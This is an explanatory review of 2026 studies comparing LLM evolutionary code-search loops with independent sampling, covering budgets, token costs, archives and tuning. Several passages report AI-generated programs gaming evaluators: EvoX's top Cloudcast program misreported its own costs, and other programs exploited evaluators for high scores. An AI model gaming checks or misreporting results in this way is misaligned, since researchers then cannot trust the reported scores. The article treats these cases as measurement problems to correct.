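| Distances between 16 points (lower) | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| 26 circles (higher) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

ShinkaEvolve, independent sampling and sequential conditioned sampling tied on two problems. On the other seven, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two and lost on five, while sequential conditioned sampling beat it on four and lost on three. These results support the claim that sequential conditioned sampling is about as good as ShinkaEvolve at this budget, but independent sampling looks somewhat weaker.

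On the 26-circle packing problem, sequential conditioned sampling beat AlphaEvolve's first published score and fell just short of ShinkaEvolve's. It matched ShinkaEvolve when the researchers spent more than $20 on the run. They also ran OpenEvolve for 300 rounds with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini. OpenEvolve failed to run on three of the nine problems, and on circle packing it scored 2.541, no better than a plain grid with one extra circle in a gap.

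The baselines were also faster, taking one to three hours per problem compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because they can generate and test many programs at once.

The weakest part of the comparison is that Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. They could measure the role of luck much better for independent sampling, because its programs don't depend on one another. If c of n programs are at least as good as ShinkaEvolve's best, the chance that a random batch of k programs contains one of them is

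1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For example, if 4 of 2,000 programs are good enough and the budget pays for 1,000, the chance is about 94 percent. A single ShinkaEvolve run doesn't allow a similar estimate, because each proposal depends on earlier ones. A luckier run could have changed several rows of the table.

The kissing number problem is the clearest reason to doubt that these results apply to larger searches. ShinkaEvolve reached 402 spheres and both baselines reached 438, all far below the earlier record of 592. AlphaEvolve reached 593. Its budget is unknown, but Gideoni and colleagues think it was probably much larger and that AlphaEvolve's users supplied more expert knowledge. Either of these could explain the gap, as could a better search method, and the experiment cannot separate the three.

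### Contests with other budgets

The baselines did better still on ALE-Bench Lite, a set of ten past programming contests from the website AtCoder. The problems are too hard to solve exactly, so contestants write programs that find good approximate answers. *ShinkaEvolve* reports starting from solutions by another AI system, ALE-Agent, and raising their scores by about 2.3 percent on average. In one contest, where programs had to draw a polygon enclosing many mackerel and few sardines on a map, the improvement would have moved the solution from fifth place to second.

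Gideoni and colleagues gave each method 50 proposals per contest. Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten contests, although sequential conditioned sampling did badly on the fish problem. An archive has little time to become useful in 50 proposals, but ShinkaEvolve's developers had used the same number.

Gideoni and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that ShinkaEvolve often edits part of a program, while the baselines write a whole new one. The other is that ShinkaEvolve works through its proposals one after another, so an early choice can lead it to worse programs later. Consistent with the second explanation, ShinkaEvolve's developers noticed that its changes tended to stay close to ALE-Agent's original solution.

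The next comparison used ten machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, each with a limit of 24 hours and one GPU. Sequential conditioned sampling beat AIDE, a loop built for such competitions, on six of the ten, while independent sampling beat it on only two. The scores from sequential conditioned sampling would have earned at least a silver medal in five competitions, compared with three for AIDE.

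Both baselines were slightly more complex here than on the mathematical problems, because the researchers let the model debug each program until it worked. Programs written in one attempt almost never ran, since the data contained details that the competition's description left out. The debugging did not require an archive or any selection by score. Independent sampling also roughly matched ShinkaEvolve in another experiment on agent scaffolds.

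### Hints in the prompt

ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for the 26 circles contains hints much like those in ThetaEvolve's, such as that hexagonal layouts are weak near the edges. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times with this prompt and three times with one that only described the task and gave the code for checking an answer. They kept the starting program and all other settings the same. ShinkaEvolve found its best known packing in all three runs with the hints and in one of the three without them.

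This experiment changes only the prompt, so it tests the effect of the hints directly, but it includes only six runs. If the hints made no difference and four of the six runs were going to succeed anyway, three of the four successes would fall in the group with hints by chance one time in five.

The same hints did not help the baselines. With ShinkaEvolve's prompt, independent sampling scored 2.626 instead of 2.632, and sequential conditioned sampling scored 2.621 instead of 2.63590. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the prompt's writers added advice to prevent mistakes they had seen ShinkaEvolve make, and such advice would be of little use to a method that makes different mistakes.

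Independent sampling did benefit when, in an earlier version of the study, the researchers gave it a function that computes the best possible radii once a program has chosen the centres. The model then had to find 52 numbers instead of 78, and independent sampling matched ShinkaEvolve's best packing within 1,000 samples. A comparison between two loops can therefore be misleading if their developers wrote different prompts, as is common when researchers copy a rival's published score instead of rerunning the rival's loop.

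### A better formulation

The strongest evidence for Gideoni and colleagues' view comes from the uncertainty inequality. The problem concerns a function f and its Fourier transform f̂, which describes f as a mixture of waves. Both f(0) and f̂(0) must be zero or less, and f must be symmetric around zero. Let A(f) be the smallest distance from zero beyond which f is never negative. Mathematicians want to know the largest constant C for which

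A(f) × A(f̂) ≥ C

holds for every such function. Any particular f gives an upper limit on C, so the aim is to find a function for which the product is small.

AlphaEvolve's users had taken over a formulation from earlier mathematicians, who looked only at functions of the form

f(x) = [α₀H₀(z) + α₁H₄(z) + α₂H₈(z) + α₃H₁₂(z)] × e^(−πx²), with z = √(2π)x.

The H terms are Hermite polynomials. Functions of this form are their own Fourier transforms, so a program only has to choose coefficients α that make f(0) = 0 and A(f) small. The mathematicians had reached 0.3523 this way. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all reached 0.3521.

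Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight coefficients instead of four. They also rescaled the polynomials, because the higher ones contain numbers large enough to cause calculation errors. With this formulation and the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482. The new formulation lowered the bound by 0.0039, about twenty times as much as the search had under the old one. People made that change before the search began, and none of the three methods could have made it, because the formulation was part of the evaluator.

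The researchers also restricted three other problems to see whether the methods would still score about the same. When no circle could have a radius above 0.1, all three methods scored 2.514. When the step function in the Erdős overlap problem could have only ten steps, all three reached 0.3824. With the same limit on the second autocorrelation inequality, ShinkaEvolve scored 0.868 and the baselines 0.867.

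The methods probably score about the same in these small search spaces because all of them get close to the best available answer. Their scores differ more in larger spaces. Without the limit of ten steps, ShinkaEvolve scored 0.8955 on the second autocorrelation inequality, while the baselines scored 0.8739 and 0.8795. AlphaEvolve's longer search reached 0.961. The formulation sets the best score any search can reach, but on a hard problem the search can still determine how close a program gets to it.

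### Hill Sampling

Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, give up less of the usual loop than Gideoni and colleagues do. Their method, Hill Sampling, keeps a single program, called the incumbent. In each round, the model receives the incumbent and writes N separate edits of it, where N is 64 or 512. The evaluator tests each one once. If xₜ is the incumbent in round t, r*ₜ is its score and y is the best of the new programs, then

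xₜ₊₁ = y if r(y) ≥ r*ₜ, and xₜ₊₁ = xₜ otherwise.

A new program with an equal score also replaces the current one, which gives the search some variety. The method has no archive or islands, and it never shows the model more than one earlier program.

Researchers at Oracle tested Hill Sampling on three problems, using a different small open-weight model for each. The last column gives the number of proposals it took to reach the best result.

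| Problem | AlphaEvolve | Hill Sampling | Model | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.635863 | 2.635983 | gpt-oss-20b | 7,168 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | OLMo-3.1-32B | 1,024 |
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower) | 0.380924 | 0.380898 | Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 35,840 |

The circle result took under five hours on eight GPUs. It exceeds the best score in the earlier ThetaEvolve paper by less than 0.00000001, so it is better to treat the two as equal. On the Erdős problem, Hill Sampling beat AlphaEvolve, but other AI systems have done better than both.

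None of the methods that Beck and colleagues tried, including Hill Sampling, matched AlphaEvolve on the set problem. They blame the starting program, which searched only among whole numbers below 250. The best known sets are sparse and contain numbers that may run into the millions. When they removed the starting program, told the model about these properties and switched to gpt-oss-20b, Hill Sampling reached 99 percent of AlphaEvolve's score. This result fits Gideoni and colleagues' argument about formulation and hints, although the change of model may also have helped.

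The value of such information varied on other problems. On the circle problem, Hill Sampling reached the same best score after the researchers removed both the hints and the starting program. On the Erdős problem, removing the starting program made Hill Sampling the worst method in the main comparison.

Beck and colleagues also used the Erdős problem to test many of the features that larger systems add. They tried several parents at once, random or deliberately different programs from the archive, several programs in one prompt, separate populations, and the output of the previous program. All of these lowered the score.

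This is evidence against archives, at least for small models on these problems, but not against iteration, because Hill Sampling builds on the highest-scoring program in every round. On the circles, Hill Sampling clearly beat a version that always edited the original program. Gideoni and colleagues' baselines, which never select by score, did worse than Hill Sampling on the circles and the Erdős problem, but better than its main result on the set problem. This comparison is only rough because the two studies used different models and numbers of proposals.

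### Larger tests of the archive

*ShinkaEvolve* had already reported a comparison between its full method and a version that always edits the best program so far. That version improved quickly at first and then levelled off, while the full rule for choosing parents kept making progress. Rejecting near-duplicates also helped considerably. In tests of *CodeEvolve*, the open-source system from 2025, a plain evolutionary loop needed more than twice as many tests to match the full system at packing 26 circles, and only the full system beat AlphaEvolve with 32 circles.

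One way to reconcile these findings with Hill Sampling is that an archive reduces the number of proposals needed. ShinkaEvolve needed about 150 to find an excellent packing, while Hill Sampling used thousands, though Beck and colleagues were not trying to keep the number low. If proposals are cheap and a computer can generate hundreds at once, the simpler method may still be the better choice.

Luck is another possible explanation, since many of these studies rely on a few runs. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* by testing 30 search procedures with more than 3.1 million proposals. They used four open-weight models on three problems, including the 26 circles, and gave every procedure the same number of proposals for a given model and problem. Their baseline, a loop that always edits the best program so far, is almost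 the same as Hill Sampling.

No procedure was significantly better than this simple loop overall. The best one usually chose the top program as the parent but picked a random earlier program 20 percent of the time. Its advantage looked significant on its own (p = 0.023), but with 30 procedures, one or two may do well by chance. After a standard correction for this, it was no longer significant (p = 0.678). The full OpenEvolve design, with its islands and MAP-Elites grid, ranked last. Gupta and colleagues estimate that it had about a 3 percent chance of beating the simple loop on most of the 12 combinations of model and problem.

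Some additions helped on particular problems. For example, occasionally choosing a parent at random helped both of the larger models on the Heilbronn problem but lowered scores elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the search procedure for each problem. Starting several procedures and dropping the weakest along the way raised their average score from 84.35 to 85.75 percent.

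Their runs had 160 to 1,600 proposals, so the results are weak evidence about searches as long as AlphaEvolve's. Runs with the same number of proposals can also use different numbers of tokens, because prompts with several example programs are longer.

### Formal proofs at hundreds of dollars

Google DeepMind has compared simple and evolutionary search at much larger budgets. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) had language models write proofs in the programming language Lean. Each proof is a program, and the Lean compiler evaluates it by checking every step.

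The basic agent consists of several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro that work independently. Each copy drafts a proof, reads the compiler's error messages and revises. If the proof still has gaps at the end of a session, the copy adds notes on what it has learned and starts the next session from that draft.

The full agent adds a shared archive of drafts, inspired by AlphaEvolve, and can call AlphaProof to fill in missing steps. The compiler can only accept or reject a finished proof, so the agent uses a cheaper model to rank unfinished ones. This model compares drafts for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the system converts its judgements into Elo ratings, as used in chess.

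The researchers ran the full agent on 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators, and it solved nine at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. One of them, problem 125, is about the sums you get by adding a number whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 to a number whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. Mathematicians had asked since 1996 whether these sums make up at least some fixed, nonzero share of the whole numbers, however far one counts. The agent proved that they don't.

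Tsoukalas and colleagues then gave the same nine problems to the basic agent, which solved all of them. On the two hardest, problems 125 and 138, the full agent cost between a fifth and a half as much as the agents without an archive. On the other seven, it cost about twice as much.

The choice of problems favoured the full agent, because the researchers included only problems it had already solved. The basic agent never tried the other 344 and might have solved some of them. Gideoni and colleagues cite the experiment as a sign that their findings hold at larger budgets. The experiment supports their findings about archives, but the basic agent revises its drafts many times, so it is much closer to Hill Sampling than to independent sampling.

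The basic agent's success surprised Tsoukalas and colleagues. They had chosen the full agent because, when they planned the project, simpler ones did poorly on competition problems. They attribute the change to better language models and the compiler's feedback, and they expect the full agent's remaining advantage to shrink as models improve. *OEIS Open* (2026), a later test of AI systems on open conjectures about number sequences, uses a simple agent from the start and limits spending to $50 per conjecture in most runs.

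The choice of model made a larger difference than the archive. When Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the basic agent on smaller Gemini models instead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agent solved none of the nine problems.

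## Does evolution beat fresh sampling at equal cost?

Gideoni and colleagues compared loops with independent sampling by giving each method the same $20, but many studies give each method the same number of proposals. Matching the number of proposals gives the loop a larger budget, because it uses several times as many tokens on one proposal as independent sampling uses on one fresh program. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and AI companies charge for them.

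### What one proposal costs

A loop's proposals cost more than fresh samples mainly because its prompts include earlier programs as well as the task description. These prompts tend to grow during a run, so later proposals cost more than early ones. Some loops also make extra model calls, for example to retry after an error or to get suggestions for where to search next.

Suppose a run makes 200 proposals at 27,000 tokens each, for a total of 5.4 million tokens. If a fresh sample uses 5,000 tokens, the same budget allows 1,080 samples. Comparing 200 proposals with 200 samples would give sampling only 1 million tokens, less than a fifth of the run's budget.

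The same numbers show how much better a loop's proposals have to be. If each fresh sample has a chance p of being good enough, the chance that at least one of n samples is good enough is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each fresh sample has a probability p = 0.001 of success, 200 samples produce at least one success about 18 percent of the time, and 1,080 samples about 66 percent. For 200 proposals from a loop to match 1,080 fresh samples, each would need a success probability of about 0.0054, more than five times that of a fresh sample. A loop can achieve this if the earlier programs in the prompt lead the model to better ones, but otherwise the money spent on including them is wasted.

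The figures in this example are close to those measured in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), an IBM study that used GPT-5 mini. Two of the study's three loops change how they search during a run. EvoX evolves its own rule for choosing parents, and AdaEvolve moves effort between islands according to recent progress.

| Method | Tokens per proposal | Model calls per proposal |
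|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 22,985 | 1.29 |
| EvoX | 26,992 | 1.82 |
| AdaEvolve | 33,907 | 1.52 |
| Independent sampling | 4,064 to 6,050 | 1 |

These are averages over five tasks. A proposal took between about 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, depending on the loop and task, and on average about six times as many as a sample. On one task, AdaEvolve's proposals took 1.9 times as many tokens as OpenEvolve's, so comparing methods by number of proposals can also be unfair when both are loops.

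Tokens are also an imperfect measure of cost. Companies usually charge less for the tokens a model reads than for those it writes, and a loop's longer prompts mostly add reading, so the gap in dollars is probably smaller than sixfold. Testing also costs money, and 1,080 samples need 1,080 tests. If each test takes hours on many chips, as in some uses of AlphaEvolve, the tests may cost more than the tokens, which would make it fairer to compare equal numbers of proposals.

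### Many short runs or a few long ones

A loop's result also depends on how its users divide the budget between separate runs. Oved, Pony and colleagues examined this in *Evolution or Illusion?* (September 2026), a month before their study of tokens. They ran the three loops on five tasks, with 40 runs of 200 iterations for each combination of loop and task. Three tasks come from computer systems: PRISM, which schedules requests to language models; Cloudcast, which plans cheap ways to send data to several clouds; and transaction scheduling. The other two are packing circles in a square and the Heilbronn triangle problem.

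Let f(xᵢ,ₛ) be the score of the program that run i produces in iteration s. The best score in that run after t iterations is

Mᵢ(t) = max f(xᵢ,ₛ) over s = 1, …, t,

and the best score over k runs is

Bₖ(t) = max Mᵢ(t) over i = 1, …, k.

The budget is k × t proposals. The researchers calculated the average value of Bₖ(t) over every possible choice of k runs from the 40 finished ones. When the 40 runs are ranked by score, the run ranked j-th from the bottom is the best of the k with probability C(j − 1, k − 1) / C(40, k), with C(a, b) defined as before.

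The best split differed between loops, tasks and budgets:

| Task | Loop | Best split of about 800 proposals | Best split of up to 8,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | EvoX | 4 runs of 196 iterations | 32 runs of 60 |
| PRISM | OpenEvolve | 36 runs of 22 | 32 runs of 171 |
| PRISM | AdaEvolve | 7 runs of 115 | 40 runs of 136 |
| Cloudcast | EvoX | 6 runs of 134 | 40 runs of 134 |
| Cloudcast | OpenEvolve | 5 runs of 162 | 40 runs of 158 |
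| Cloudcast | AdaEvolve | 7 runs of 114 | 40 runs of 83 |

With 800 proposals on PRISM, EvoX did best with a few long runs and OpenEvolve with many short ones. The scores hardly varied, so this difference is not very important. EvoX averaged 26.254 with one full run and reached 26.256 with forty. On Cloudcast, which is a better guide, AdaEvolve reached its best score with forty runs of 83 iterations each, and extending those runs to 200 iterations gained nothing.

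The ranking of the loops also changed with the number of runs. In this table, higher scores are better:

| Task | Loop | One run, on average | Best of forty runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudcast | EvoX | 0.00119 | 0.00182 |
| Cloudcast | OpenEvolve | 0.00133 | 0.00152 |
| Cloudcast | AdaEvolve | 0.00150 | 0.00159 |
| Heilbronn | EvoX | 0.02955 | 0.03523 |
| Heilbronn | OpenEvolve | 0.02931 | 0.03388 |
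| Heilbronn | AdaEvolve | 0.03039 | 0.03498 |

On Cloudcast, EvoX ranked last with one run and first with forty. Rankings can reverse like this when one loop's scores vary much more between runs than another's. Suppose loop A scores 10 in every run, while loop B scores 5 in nine runs out of ten and 20 in the tenth. With one run each, A does better on average, scoring 10 to B's 6.5. With ten runs each, B's best score averages about 14.8, while A's is still 10.

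But EvoX's first place on Cloudcast is doubtful. In October, the group checked what appear to be the same runs and found that EvoX's top program had reported its own costs incorrectly. Without that program, and with a smaller budget, EvoX and AdaEvolve scored about the same. The reversal on Heilbronn is smaller but more reliable, because its evaluator checks each answer properly.

Running forty loops to the end takes a lot of compute. Gupta and colleagues found that a run's score at the halfway point predicted its final score well, with a correlation above 0.70 for 11 of their 12 combinations of model and problem. The best version of their policy for dropping weak runs started with 12 runs and cut them to five a quarter of the way through, two at the halfway point and one at three quarters. This used as much compute as five complete runs.

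### Six hundred runs priced in tokens

For the October study, Oved and colleagues plotted the best score in each of 600 finished runs against the tokens used so far. They also drew 8,000 independent samples for each task from the same model. After removing programs that scored well by exploiting the evaluator, they could compare the two methods at any token budget, using the loop's best result at its best number of runs and the best result that sampling would get on average.

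The table shows how much higher the loops scored than sampling. Each range covers the three loops. The last two columns come from smaller repeats of the experiment with other models.

| Task | GPT-5 mini, equal proposals | GPT-5 mini, equal tokens | Claude Haiku 4.5, equal tokens | Gemini 2.5 Flash, equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 31 to 33% | 23 to 28% | 17 to 26% | Not tested |
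| Cloudcast | 2 to 6% | −1 to 5% | Not tested | 53 to 59% |
| Circle packing | 2 to 4% | 1 to 4% | 1 to 7% | Not tested |
| Transaction scheduling | 3 to 4% | 2 to 4% | Not tested | 15 to 25% |
| PRISM | 0% | 0% | Not tested | 6 to 15% |

With GPT-5 mini, evolution's advantage over fresh sampling at equal tokens was 5 percent or less for 12 of the 15 combinations of task and loop. For the other three, all on Heilbronn, it was 23 to 28 percent. Sampling did better only against OpenEvolve on Cloudcast, and that difference was within the margin of error.

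Oved and colleagues conclude that the margin used to justify these systems is often an accounting artifact, but their results support a weaker claim. Switching from equal proposals to equal tokens lowered evolution's average advantage only from 9 to 7 percent, so with this model it was small either way. Six times as many samples made little difference because sampling had mostly stopped improving. The last doubling of samples raised the score by 0.00 percent on circle packing, 0.38 percent on PRISM and 0.44 percent on transaction scheduling, though it added 1.37 percent on Heilbronn and 3.63 percent on Cloudcast.

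A small percentage difference in score can also mean a large difference in quality. For the 26 circles, the best known packing scores less than 4 percent more than an obvious layout, a plain grid with one extra circle.

With only 8,000 samples, the researchers could compare the two methods only up to 28 to 48 million tokens, depending on the task, or about a fifth of what the loops used in total. At that point the loops were still improving, while sampling had largely levelled off. The reported margins are therefore lower bounds on evolution's advantage in a longer search, though this is less certain for Cloudcast, where more samples were still helping.

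### Why Heilbronn may be different

Oved and colleagues suggest that editing a good program keeps helping on the Heilbronn problem because the problem allows a long series of improvements. On the other tasks, a fresh program was almost as good as an edited one.

The geometry may help explain this. Eleven points form 165 triangles, and the score is the area of the smallest. If any three points lie on a line, the score is zero. Each point belongs to 45 triangles, so moving it to enlarge one can shrink another. A program that already places all the points well is hard to write from scratch, so it is worth keeping. In the earlier $20 comparison, independent sampling also did worse on this problem than the two methods that reused earlier programs.

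Whether evolution beats sampling depends on the model as well as the task. On Cloudcast, the loops scored about the same as sampling with GPT-5 mini, but more than 50 percent higher with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Evolution seems to help most when a model's first attempts are much worse than what it can reach by revising them.

### Other comparisons at a fixed budget

Xing, He and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, tested a simple loop that needs no long prompts. They divided C model calls into T generations of N programs each (C = T × N). With T = 1, the model writes all the programs without seeing any results, which amounts to independent sampling. With more generations, it edits the best program so far.

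All the programs in a generation share the same prompt, so the computer can process it once and reuse the result. For a given model and number of calls, the compute used varied by less than 15 percent between splits. Evolution therefore doesn't have to use six times as much compute per program.

The researchers tested small open-weight models and scored the results on a scale where 1 is the best published result. With 128 calls to Qwen3-8B, the best split beat a single generation by 0.119 on the circles and by 0.102 on the problem of spacing 16 points evenly. With 512 calls, the advantage on the spacing problem fell to 0.016 for Qwen3-8B but was still 0.115 for the larger Qwen3-14B. These figures slightly overstate evolution's advantage, because the researchers picked the best split after seeing the results.

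Other direct comparisons count programs instead of tokens. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), which introduced TTT-Discover, gave OpenEvolve and independent sampling 25,600 programs each from the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Sampling did better on the Erdős overlap problem (0.380906 against 0.380965, where lower is better), and OpenEvolve did better on both autocorrelation inequalities. OpenEvolve was at a disadvantage because its prompts were longer than sampling's and grew so long that the model often ran out of room before finishing its answer.

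*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) compares the two methods on programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity. With 64 proposals per run from Claude Haiku 4.5, the evolved programs kept improving, while fresh sampling gained little after the first programs. Longer prompts may have given evolution a larger budget here too, but more samples would probably not have closed the gap if sampling had already levelled off.

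A system can also use its budget to work more carefully on each program. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada's *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* compares its own system, Vesper, with OpenEvolve on the 26 circles. In Vesper, a coding agent runs and debugs each program before submitting it. Both systems used GPT-5.2-Codex and had 40 million tokens each. Vesper, run without its check for exploits or its database of past attempts, produced 452 programs at about 90,000 tokens each and reached 2.63599. OpenEvolve produced 1,510 at about 26,500 tokens each and reached only 2.54142.

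Vesper's tokens cost more, so the researchers also let OpenEvolve spend the same amount of money, about $392. Using the cheaper GPT-5.2, OpenEvolve produced 4,239 programs, but its best result was 2.502. This is good evidence that a few carefully tested programs can beat many quick ones. It is weaker evidence for evolution, because an agent can improve a single program by repeatedly testing and fixing it, without an archive. Giving the agents access to the database of earlier attempts did not clearly help. The experiment covered only one task, with two runs per setup, and did not include independent sampling.

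Ellis and Castro (2026), in *Don't Gamble, GAMBLe*, tested stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They made more than 760 runs of up to 60 iterations and found no model or search method that was best overall. One task was to pack shapes made of small squares into as small a rectangle as possible. With Opus 4.6, a simple loop had a median score of 21.5, while EvoX's median was 46 points higher and AdaEvolve's was 5 points lower. With GPT-5.4, the simple loop's median was 28.7 and AdaEvolve's was zero.

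Ellis and Castro treat independent sampling as the limiting case of a loop in which earlier results never change the prompt. Sampling can find only programs that the model might write from that one prompt. A loop can go further by building better prompts, but only if the scores separate better programs from worse ones. On a problem about finding a path through a grid, the evaluator gave zero to every invalid path, however close it came to being valid, and all 286 runs scored zero. A loop with no differences in score to select on is just a more expensive way to sample. The study counted iterations rather than cost, so it can't show whether the loops that did help were worth what they cost.

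### A test for frontier models

Most direct comparisons with fresh sampling used small or inexpensive models. Studies of stronger models at equal spending have mainly compared one search system with another. In *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three adaptive loops $5 per run with GPT-5.4 and $1 with the open-weight GLM-5. On one task, $1 paid for 53 iterations of AdaEvolve but 80 of EvoX. A loop that accounted for the cost of each step had the best average score on all eight tasks with both models.

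In *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent using the more recent Claude Opus 5 chooses which earlier programs to look at. It regularly starts again with an empty context because rereading a long history costs money. On a task about speeding up low-level code, it got the best result of the search systems compared at the same budget. This suggests that a strong model can direct its own search, but not that it needs the earlier programs. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) lets agents run experiments between submissions, but a version without the experiments might catch up if it spent the same total amount on more programs.

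A decisive test would run one frontier model with the same task description, hints and starting program in three setups: independent sampling, a simple loop that edits the best program, and a loop with a full archive. If the model works as a coding agent, the independent agents should also be able to test and debug their programs, but not see one another's work. Each setup would have dozens of runs and the same amount of money to spend on tokens and tests. The researchers would choose the tasks in advance, remove exploits, and continue until the scores in every setup had levelled off.

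Such a test would be expensive but possible. In the study by Oved and colleagues, forty runs of one loop on one task used 194 million tokens on average. At the $9.77 per million tokens that Ishibashi and colleagues paid for GPT-5.2-Codex, those forty runs would cost about $1,900. Running three loops forty times on each of five tasks would cost about $28,000.

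## Do long runs keep producing new ideas?

A loop's score can keep rising after the loop stops producing new ideas. In the 26-circle packing problem, switching from a rule that shrinks overlapping circles to a numerical solver changes the program's structure, while giving the solver more steps changes only a constant. Either change can raise the score. If later rounds mostly adjust constants, a longer run would only refine an existing idea, and ordinary tuning software could do the same work.

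### What 121 runs changed

Pelleriti and colleagues recorded 121 runs in a dataset called EvoTrace. They used four frameworks (OpenEvolve, GEPA, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX) and five language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a reasoning model from DeepSeek. The runs covered six mathematical problems and the ten programming contests in ALE-Bench Lite. Each run had 100 iterations, and the runs produced 10,672 programs in total.

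The researchers defined nine types of edit and had a language model label every edit, often with more than one type. One researcher labelled 200 edits without seeing the model's answers, and the two sets of labels matched exactly on 74.5 percent of them.

Tuning a constant was the most common type. The edits that most often improved on the parent program were of other kinds:

| Type of edit | Number of edits | Odds ratio for a higher score |
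|---|---|---|
| Adds or removes an outside library | 104 | 3.58 |
| Does the same calculation faster | 464 | 1.61 |
| Replaces the core of the algorithm | 1,075 | 1.55 |

An odds ratio of 1.55 is a moderate advantage. If 20 percent of other edits raised the score, about 28 percent of these edits would. The figure for libraries is the least reliable, because there were few library edits and the model had trouble labelling them.

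Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that most gains come from types of edit that the search seldom makes. Their odds ratios support a narrower claim, because they are based on how often an edit beats its parent, which can itself be a poor program. Among edits that set a new best score for the whole run, tuning was 1.32 times as common as among all edits, and efficiency edits were 1.49 times as common. Edits that replaced the core of the algorithm did not stand out in this group. Tuning therefore contributes to new best scores and also accounts for many of the edits between them.

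The runs also brought back code they had deleted. In a typical run, about 30 percent of the added lines matched lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, usually about five iterations before. In one run on the Heilbronn problem, the loop deleted a line that set a cooling rate to 0.99992, restored it a few iterations later, and then deleted and restored it again. The paper's main text describes the matching lines as identical to the deleted ones, but according to an appendix, the figure also includes lines with changed numbers and edits to comments or spacing. The share of exact repeats is therefore probably lower.

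The share of repeated lines grew during 118 of the 121 runs. Some growth is expected because deleted lines accumulate, which makes a match more likely. Asking for small patches may also cause some of the repetition. In one contest, lines that brought back old code with a new number made up 20 percent of the changed code when DeepSeek's model wrote patches, but 2 percent when it rewrote the whole program each time.

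The winning program was usually only a few generations from the starting program, with a median of six on the mathematical problems and four in the contests. A typical run found its best program about three quarters of the way through on the mathematical problems and about halfway through in the contests. Some of the best contest scores also dropped on private tests. Pelleriti and colleagues point out that most of the budget went to branches that did not lead to the winning program.

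However, a short line of descent is normal in a branching search. If a loop picked every parent at random from all its programs so far, its 100th proposal would be, on average, about 5.2 generations from the start (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100). Programs on other branches can also help by serving as examples in the prompt.

### Tuning a program from the middle of a run

To separate tuning from new structure, Pelleriti and colleagues treat a program p as a structure s with a list of adjustable constants θ, so that p = s(θ). They take one program from the middle of a run, keep its structure s₀ and search for better constants. The tuning gap is

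Δ(s₀) = f_evo − max f(s₀(θ)) over all θ,

where f is the evaluator's score and f_evo is the best score of the whole run. A large positive gap means that the run went on to find something that tuning could not supply. If the gap is zero or negative, tuning the earlier program would have done at least as well as finishing the run.

The researchers had a language model choose up to eight constants in each program and suggest a range for each. They then used Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses the results of earlier tests to choose which values to try next. They ran only 24 tests per program, and the first eight used random values.

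Tuning improved 22 of 36 programs and left 8 unchanged. For the other 6, it found nothing as good as the original constants. The researchers compared 15 of the tuned programs with the best score of the run each came from, and tuning matched or beat the run on 13. They did not explain why they chose those 15. In the most extreme case, a run on the Heilbronn problem reached 0.521 after 100 iterations, while tuning one of its earlier programs gave 0.886.

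This is good evidence that the later rounds of these runs achieved little that tuning could not. It doesn't show that the whole run was tuning, because the loop had already produced the structure of the mid-run program. Also, only the mid-run program was tuned. If the final program had a better structure but badly chosen constants, tuning both might have put it ahead again.

### Replaying the breakthroughs

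A breakthrough could also be luck. The researchers chose 36 moments when a run had found a new best program, gave a model the same prompt ten more times for each, and scored the new programs. The median rate of valid programs was 100 percent, but the model almost never reproduced the original. The new programs reached a median of 76 percent of the original's score.

The 76 percent is a share of the breakthrough's score, not of its improvement over the parent program, so it doesn't show that a different program can largely reproduce the gain, as Pelleriti and colleagues conclude. On the 26 circles, 76 percent would be a score of about 2.0, far below the 2.5 of a plain grid. Results also varied widely. Replays of one circle-packing breakthrough scored about the same as the original, while for another program only half the replays passed the evaluator. Comparing the replays with the parent program's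 score would show more clearly how much of each breakthrough was luck.

The tuning test and the replay test provide little evidence about longer searches or stronger models. A loop may go a long time without a new structure and then find one. These runs had about 100 proposals each, while AlphaEvolve's searches use thousands. None of the five models was among the strongest available by late 2026.

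### Language models against tuning software

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) points out that research agents would offer little beyond existing tuning software if they only adjusted numbers. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In autoresearch, a language model edits the code that trains a much smaller language model. Each version of the code trains a model for five minutes on one GPU. The score, in bits per byte, measures how well the trained model predicts new text, and lower is better.

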